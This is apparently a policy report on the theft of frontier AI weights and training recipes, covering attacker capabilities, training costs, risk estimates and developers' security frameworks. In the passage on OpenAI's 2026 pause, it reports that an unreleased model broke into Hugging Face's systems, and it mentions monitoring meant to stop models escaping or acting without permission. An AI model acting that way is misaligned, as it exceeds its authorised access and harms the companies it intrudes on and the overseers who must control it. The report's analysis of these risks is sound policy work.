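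Most weak attackers will get a free model long before they can afford to train their own. In 2025, the best open models that could run on a single consumer graphics card were no more than a year behind the frontier on several measures, according to *Epoch AI's Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Falling training costs would matter far more if open-weight developers stopped publishing models above some level of danger. A group that wanted such a model would then have to steal or train one, and a leaked recipe might make training slightly more feasible.

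### Using stolen techniques on free models

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that even individuals might be able to strengthen a public model with post-training and inference techniques. An individual could start as soon as they had such a technique.

One reason this is cheap is that nobody has to adjust the whole model. In low-rank adaptation, one of the techniques that RAND lists, the developer leaves a table of weights W as it is and trains two much smaller tables, A and B, whose product is added to it:

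W′ = W + B · A

If W is an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, it contains about 67 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain about 262,000, or 0.4 per cent as many. A variant also stores the original weights in fewer bits, so the job fits on fewer chips.

Other techniques on the list require no training. A program around the model can let it search for documents, run calculations or call other software. A second model can check several attempts at a problem and pick the best. Simply asking some models to work step by step has improved their answers.

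Such techniques can greatly improve a model. Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed them in the 2023 paper *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, which Gundlach and colleagues build on. Most raised scores on the relevant tests more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. When a technique required further training, that training typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original run. For a model that cost $190 million to train, that is less than $1.9 million, which is cheap for a company but too much for most gangs.

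Reasoning models are a more recent example. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that switching from conventional to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute for the main training run, although the new models cost much more to use. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its capability index have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Companies were also spending more on training throughout this period, so better techniques explain only part of the difference.

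If the leaders' effective compute grows between 15- and 30-fold a year, as in the earlier calculation for states, a fivefold gain from a secret technique of this kind equals about six or seven months of progress. Open models trail closed ones by roughly that much, so one very good stolen technique could bring a small team's open model close to the frontier on the tasks it helps with.

This probably overstates what a thief gains. The companies that publish open models have already applied every technique they know, and combined improvements usually yield less than the sum of their separate gains. The examples in RAND's list are also public, since nobody outside the companies can list their secrets. An attacker can already use everything on the list, so a thief gains only what hasn't been published.

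OpenAI's 2025 study of gpt-oss comes closest to a test of this route, because its researchers were in much the same position as a well-funded gang that had stolen the company's post-training recipe. Most of the gain in biology came from steps that need no secret recipe, and the model's hacking ability hardly improved. But OpenAI had already used similar methods to build gpt-oss, so the recipe might improve another company's model more. The experiment is also more than a year old, and reinforcement learning has improved since.

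The valuable part of a post-training recipe may be the training tasks rather than a trick that fits in a message. Reinforcement learning needs thousands of tasks on which a program can judge the model's success, and a frontier company may spend a lot of time and money building them. A small team could use these tasks at once if the thief copied them along with the method, but would have to build its own if the thief had only a description.

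### Training a specialised model

The figures so far are for general-purpose models, but a model that does one scientific job can be far smaller. Pilz and colleagues give the example of an early version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Training it took about 10²⁰ operations, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took and a millionth of a 10²⁶-operation run. That much computing would cost about $190 at October's H100 prices, although the developers spent far more on research and staff.

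Biological models have grown since AlphaFold. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, has 40 billion weights and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The formula used earlier for DeepSeek's V3 gives about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which would cost around $4 million. A university consortium or almost any state can afford that, but a crime syndicate or terrorist group would find it difficult.

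Recipes for specialised models are therefore an exception to the rule that stolen recipes help only rich attackers. The exception is smaller than one would expect from the prices, because scientists tend to publish this work. The Arc Institute, for example, released Evo 2's weights, training code and data, so nobody needs to steal them. Theft would matter only for models whose developers had kept their methods private.

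An attacker who trained such a model would also need the expertise to use it. A chatbot can explain a procedure to a novice, but a protein model returns structures or sequences that mean little to someone without training. The user then has to make and test something in a laboratory, where AI gave novices little measurable help in the 2025 trial. Trained scientists with a laboratory are best placed to use a stolen biological recipe, and they are more likely to work for a state than for a small terrorist group.

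Data can be another barrier. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants to make the model less useful for harm. Someone who had only the training method would not automatically have the data needed for a harmful version.

Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but they make an exception for some specialised models. They also doubt that having a stronger model would always help defenders in biology. Even an excellent protein predictor might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone had designed with a slightly worse predictor.

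### Selling the recipe or publishing the results

A thief who cannot use a recipe could sell it to someone who can, but there is no public record of a completed sale of a frontier developer's recipe.

A sale also moves the recipe from a weak attacker to a buyer with thousands of chips. The seller gets money, which might pay for another kind of attack. Other weak attackers gain nothing until the buyer has trained a model and its weights reach them.

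A buyer could use a stolen recipe to train and publish a model in a few months. With 50,000 H100 chips, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about two months. The buyer would also need time beforehand to adapt the recipe to its own chips and data, and afterwards for post-training and testing, so half a year from theft to publication would be quick. It could take less time if the buyer wanted only one technique and already had a training run planned.

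The buyer might well publish the model it trains with the recipe. Many Chinese companies already release weights to win users, and releasing a newly trained model, unlike publishing stolen weights, would probably not expose the theft.

The weakest attackers would get a better free model somewhat sooner. Suppose an open-weight developer obtains a recipe six months ahead of its own. By the earlier estimates, this is equivalent to 1.7 to 2.4 times as much training compute, or two to three months of the leaders' overall progress. Everyone who downloads the developer's models would get the improvement that much earlier, including criminals and terrorists who never knew about the theft. The gain would be larger if the stolen recipe were further ahead.

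Nobody has shown that a published model came from a stolen recipe. The closest known case is distillation, in which a company trains its model on another model's answers. American agencies have accused Chinese companies of distilling closed models, and several of those companies publish their weights. If the accusations are right, anyone with an internet connection can already download some of what was taken. Distillation takes answers rather than training methods, but the gains from a stolen recipe could spread the same way, through published weights.

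A thief could also publish the recipe, perhaps after a developer refused to pay a ransom. DeepSeek's paper on R1 gives some idea of what might follow, although DeepSeek published its own work. Once a method is public, every open-weight developer can try it in its next model, and university researchers can look for cheaper versions. A public leak could therefore make training affordable sooner, because many people would be building on the recipe.

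Once the weights are public, running them also gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming has fallen five- to tenfold a year. Better algorithms account for about a threefold fall each year. A capability that now needs the ten-trillion-weight model in the earlier example, at $440,000 a month, might cost between $44,000 and $88,000 a month a year later, usually because a smaller model can do the same work. A gang that could not afford the first published model would soon be able to afford one with the same capability.

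## What does the difference imply for misuse risk, competitive risk and what to protect first?

The risk that an attacker poses by stealing weights or a recipe depends on three factors:

R = O · U · H

O is the chance that the attacker obtains the asset. U is the chance that the attacker can then use it to run or train a model. H is the harm the attacker would do beyond what it could have done without the asset, averaged over successes and failures. For criminals and terrorists, H is mostly damage from misuse. For rival companies and many states, it is mostly the consequences of a developer or its country losing a lead.

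Because the factors multiply, the risk stays small if any one is close to zero. A developer's security lowers O, limits on the sale of advanced chips lower U (mainly for recipes), and checks on orders for synthetic DNA lower H.

The ratings in this table are judgements drawn from the evidence on each attacker. Nobody has the data to turn them into probabilities.

| Attacker | Stolen asset | Chance of getting it (O) | Chance of using it (U) | Extra harm if used (H) |
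|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | Weights | Low | High | Low; moderate just after a jump in hacking skill |
| Criminals | Recipe | Moderate, mostly in fragments | Very low, except for sale or ransom | Low |
| Terrorist groups | Weights | Very low alone; high after a public leak | Moderate | Possibly extreme, but very uncertain |
| Terrorist groups | Recipe | Low | Very low | As for weights, if the group could ever train a model |
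| Rival companies | Weights | Low | Moderate, and only in private | Low; high if the model can do AI research |
| Rival companies | Recipe | High for single ideas, lower for complete code | High | Moderate |
| States | Weights | High for the most capable, low for many others | High | Moderate; high if the model can do AI research |
| States | Recipe | High for the most capable | High with an AI industry, very low without | Moderate |

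The high ratings for capable states rest partly on what their spies have done elsewhere. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo describes how hackers, probably working for Russia's foreign intelligence service, tampered with software updates from the company SolarWinds. About 18,000 organisations installed the hackers' backdoor. The hackers chose more than 200 of these for closer attention, including Microsoft and the Pentagon, and kept their access undetected for about 14 months. Closed models lead freely available ones by three to eight months, so a state with 14 months inside an AI company could take more than one generation of models.

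Weak attackers would gain most from weights but can seldom steal them. They have a better chance of picking up parts of a recipe, but can do little with them. If every attacker had to steal for itself, criminals and terrorists would therefore pose a fairly small risk. But stolen files can change hands. For a weak group, the chance of getting the weights is roughly

O ≈ d + s · r

where d is the chance that the group steals them itself, s is the chance that someone else does, and r is the chance that the other thief's copy then reaches the group. For a terrorist group, d is close to zero, so almost all the risk comes from s · r. A developer that keeps out gangs, disloyal employees and states therefore also protects the public from terrorists who could never have broken in.

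Nevo uses a calculation to show how hard it is to rule out theft by employees. Suppose that 50 people can read the weights, and the chief executive is 98 per cent sure that each one won't steal them. If each person decides independently, the chance that nobody steals the weights is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. With 99.9 per cent confidence in each person, it rises to 95 per cent. But Dean estimates that about 1,000 people at a leading company have broad access to its training methods. Even with 99.9 per cent confidence in each of them, the chance that they all keep the secret is only 37 per cent.

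These percentages are based on confidence in a colleague, not a measured rate of theft, so none of them is a forecast. They are useful for comparing 50 people with 1,000.

### Does a theft matter less as time passes?

Nevo told Rodriguez that whether stolen weights lose their value once the next generation of models appears depends on what the attacker wants. When countries compete for the most capable models, a newer model makes the stolen one less useful, although the country that stole it might still be years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Nevo worries more about misuse, where a model's age matters much less.

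A stolen model's capability stays fixed unless the thief improves it. A competitor cares about how far the stolen model lags behind the best model in the world, and that gap grows every month. Someone planning an attack cares only whether the stolen model is capable enough for the attack, which doesn't depend on how good the best model is.

The argument holds only until anyone can download a model with capability T for free. After that, the theft no longer adds to the danger.

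The other is that T can rise as defenders prepare. In hacking it may rise quickly, because a software company can fix a flaw within days and so block attacks that rely on it. In biology it probably rises more slowly, since new vaccines and better disease surveillance can take years. A stolen model could therefore stay useful for biological weapons much longer than for hacking, where its usefulness may fade within months.

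Developers should therefore protect weights according to what a model can do, however old it is. If a model can give serious help with biological weapons, a company that replaces it still has to guard the old weights or delete every copy.

Recipes lose value in a different way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the time an insight stays valuable its "shelf life", and they say it ends when a better technique replaces the insight or someone else discovers it independently. The advantage from an insight can last from weeks to years. Nevo's exception for misuse hardly applies to recipes, because the attackers most interested in mass harm can rarely use a recipe while it is new.

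His remark about years of advantage dates from August 2024. A single theft of weights now saves months for a country whose own companies trail by several months, but it could still save years for a country with no AI industry.

### Is a lost lead itself dangerous?

The theft of a training recipe looks mainly like a commercial loss, but it could also make a catastrophe more likely. A developer that is well ahead can stop to test a model or fix its faults without a competitor overtaking it. If someone steals the work that put it ahead, the same delay might let a competitor overtake it, so it has a reason to hurry.

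Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, ties one safety commitment to its lead over competitors. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A theft that let a competitor catch up could therefore release Anthropic from the promise. If the theft went unnoticed, Anthropic might keep delaying while the thief moved ahead.

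How much this matters depends on how much of the lead disappears. By the earlier estimates, a recipe six months ahead of the thief's own is worth two to three months of the leaders' overall progress. Stealing it would cut a six-month lead to three or four months, and the remaining lead would still be longer than the pauses OpenAI made in the summer of 2026. After one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It also held back its largest planned run, which it restarted on August 28 (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

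A developer with a three-month lead could spend up to three months on precautions before a rival caught up. Stealing a model that can do AI research could do far more damage, because the thief might keep pace with the leader from then on.

One reply is that a lead makes nobody safer unless the leader uses it for safety. A company can also use a lead to win customers, and Anthropic alone decides whether its lead is significant. OpenAI slowed down in August despite having close competitors, so a company doesn't always need a comfortable lead to take precautions. But it paused for weeks, and nobody knows whether it would have accepted a six-month delay.

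Other people doubt that keeping recipes secret is good for society. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the question "highly contested" and take no side. They point out that spreading a technique for better medical reasoning has very different consequences from spreading one that makes weapons of mass destruction easier to build. Most insights improve models in general, so they can help with both medicine and weapons.

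Companies have used reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, to make their models more helpful and to train them to refuse dangerous requests. Its inventors published the core method in 2017. If one company had kept the method secret, its competitors' models might have been less capable and harder to control.

Secrecy also makes a company harder to check. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and its policy allows it to remove details of its training methods to protect its intellectual property. An outside scientist may need those details to judge whether a model is safe. To address this, Anthropic shows fuller versions to selected reviewers. It requires such a review when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would consider important.

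The case for openness also has a weakness, because nobody can take back a published method. If it later helps free models do something dangerous, every developer will already have it. A company could publish its safety techniques and keep secret those that only save computing power, but the two can be hard to separate, as with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest judging each insight individually, by the harm it could enable and how soon others would find it anyway. They add that the right answer may change as models become more capable.

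Theft of the recipes for today's ordinary models probably has a real but modest effect on safety. The effect would be larger if the thief were less careful than the victim, or if the methods led directly to models that do AI research. Anthropic's policy also reflects that it matters who the thief is. Anthropic thinks that if a credible safety regime covered the whole industry, the developers under it would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights.

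### Different levels for weights and recipes

RAND designed its security levels so that a company can protect its weights and its recipe to different standards. Each of the five levels should stop attackers at the same-numbered step of the OC scale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that chooses the fourth level for its weights and the second for its recipe, because it thinks attackers are more likely to want the weights. The opposite choice would make less sense, because the levels for recipes build on those for weights.

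The gap between the two standards also saves a lot of trouble. For recipes, the first two levels mostly require practices that any careful company would follow. Employees start to notice the restrictions at the third level, because the company sorts its information by sensitivity.

At the fourth and fifth levels, researchers might have to work in isolated rooms shielded to keep electronic signals from escaping, pass government-style background checks, and accept limits on their travel and on whom they talk to. The company would tell each team only what it needed to know. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the conflict between security and productivity to be sharper for recipes than for weights, because a company can lock up a file without restricting every conversation. They also think some of these measures may be impossible without a government's help.

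Nobody has published a good measurement of how much this would cost a frontier developer or slow its work. OpenAI wrote that stricter security for its research had brought "great cost and delays". It also said that its new monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the inference it monitors. OpenAI introduced these measures mainly to stop its own models from escaping or misbehaving, so they are only a rough guide to what stopping thieves would take. Some of them, such as cutting risky work off from the internet, would also hinder thieves.

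Anthropic has tried to measure directly how much extreme security would reduce its productivity. *Previous goals*, an archive of its past safety targets, describes a project to simulate the company's main workflows under such security, including isolated networks. Anthropic postponed the first phase from May to the end of September 2026 so that its staff could work on more immediate improvements. By October, it had built trial environments and run real work in them, but it has not published the result. It gave little attention to physical security.

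Going by the risk ratings, basic security for both weights and recipes should come first, because it costs little and stops the amateurs and lone professionals who make up most attackers. The weights of any model that could seriously help someone kill large numbers of people should come next. The company has to protect every copy of these weights, including those of unreleased models, versions without refusals and models it no longer sells. Security for these copies has to stop disloyal employees and organised gangs, because they are the most likely sources of a public leak.

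After that, the company should protect the parts of its recipe that would save a competitor the most and that outsiders would take longest to discover. A new way to choose training data may qualify, because customers can't see it in the finished product. The general idea of a reasoning model would not, since competitors copied it within months.

This order changes as models approach the ability to do AI research. A stolen copy could then help a state catch up. The methods for building such a model exist before its weights do, which is why Aschenbrenner wanted companies to protect their secrets years earlier. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may eventually need the highest security levels to start planning the slowest parts now, such as secure buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks.

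### What developers have committed to

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a framework that links a model's dangerous capabilities to the protection it needs. Anthropic's current version, which took effect in July 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model that reaches "High" capability, and also during development if the model reaches "Critical" capability. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

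Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework borrows RAND's levels directly. The entries for it in the table describe the framework as it stood in 2025.

| Developer | Capability | Attackers to stop | Protection | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and fairly small teams | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights | Anthropic expects to meet this |
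| Anthropic | Replacing the top specialists needed for new weapons of this kind | Well-resourced teams | Roughly RAND's fourth level | Recommendation for the industry |
| Anthropic | Automating or dramatically speeding up AI research | Top states, and insiders with full access | Roughly RAND's fourth level | Recommendation for the industry |
| OpenAI | "High" in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | Not specified | Safeguards before release | Requirement |
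| OpenAI | "Critical" in the same areas | Not specified | Safeguards during development too | Requirement |
| Google DeepMind | Serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks | Lone professionals | RAND's second level | Recommendation |
| Google DeepMind | Greatly speeding up AI research | Crime syndicates and insiders | RAND's third level | Recommendation |
| Google DeepMind | Automating AI research | Ordinary state operations | RAND's fourth level | Recommendation |

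Google DeepMind and Anthropic differ on how much security the risk of misuse calls for. Google DeepMind recommends less security for a model that could help with weapons than for one that could speed up AI research. That leaves the model that could help with weapons exposed to gangs and insiders who might leak it. Anthropic recommends the fourth level of security both for models that could speed up AI research and for models that could help create new biological weapons.

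Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all pay much more attention to weights than to recipes. Anthropic's thresholds mention the theft of weights but never of training methods. Google DeepMind uses security levels that RAND created for weights in 2024, before RAND had any for insights. In August 2026, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in its new model, Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists stricter controls, including better protection and encryption for model weights, but none specifically for training know-how.

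The companies do protect their recipes, but mostly outside these thresholds. In October 2024, Anthropic published plans to limit which employees could see its training techniques and settings, and to monitor access to valuable intellectual property as well as to weights. In July 2026, the company stopped promising to show complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a version with a few parts removed.

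That emphasis on weights is reasonable for frameworks about catastrophic misuse. It is harder to defend for thresholds about automated AI research, where the danger comes largely from a competitor catching up, which a stolen recipe would also help it do.

OpenAI's description of the dangers from Astra does not mention theft. In September, after concluding that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI named two ways it could lead to severe harm, which were malicious people using the model and the model acting without permission. A thief with the weights would be a malicious user, but OpenAI's main defences against malicious users are refusals, filters and account checks, which would not stop the thief.

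The law also imposes some obligations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice, and it covers cybersecurity for models under EU rules.

### Do the commitments go far enough?

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. In February 2026, a new version replaced much of this commitment with public goals and recommendations, and this is the change Anthropic's critics object to most. A review on Substack, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that it broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

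An Anthropic insider defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, noting that Anthropic could always revise the policy and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That account is fair, but outsiders can't rely much on a promise that the company can withdraw under pressure.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, finds it unclear how much assurance OpenAI requires before accepting its own safeguards. The reviewer also thought the framework's "Critical" threshold for hacking sounded extremely high. Astra reached that threshold less than a year and a half after OpenAI published that version of the framework.

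The same reviewer considered biological and cyber misuse relatively low-stakes for models that stay on a company's servers, because the company can withdraw a model that people are clearly misusing. That reasoning fails if someone steals the weights, so a developer that relies on being able to withdraw its model needs good security.

Another weakness is that Anthropic's current security standard does not have to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Anthropic excluded them in May 2025, reasoning that the main biological danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a single trick that defeats a model's safeguards on almost any request, was more likely to cause this than a theft. It added that few employees could steal a model.

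One employee who publishes the weights would give large numbers of people an unguarded model. The developer could not recall the published weights, though it can fix a jailbreak. RAND's third security level is meant to stop insiders, including senior researchers.

The most serious criticism is that even the recommended security levels are too low. RAND's fourth level is not meant to stop the top-priority operations of the leading cyber nations, and a model that could automate AI research would be an obvious target for such an operation. Greenblatt thinks a model like that needs protection against these attacks. Anthropic's recommendation allows for a higher level in principle, because the level depends on the strongest plausible attacker outside a credible safety regime.

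Time may also be short. In its list of current safety goals, Anthropic writes that its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It is targeting July 1, 2027 for a major hardening of its internal systems. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but by October it planned to move some inference into isolated environments soon.

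A company that adopted the highest level alone would slow its own research while its competitors carried on. Anthropic cites this kind of problem as its reason for recommending measures it will not promise to take alone. An agreement between developers would help, but each would have to trust that the others were complying. Security is hard to demonstrate in public, and Anthropic removes some details from its published goals so that attackers don't learn too much about its defences.
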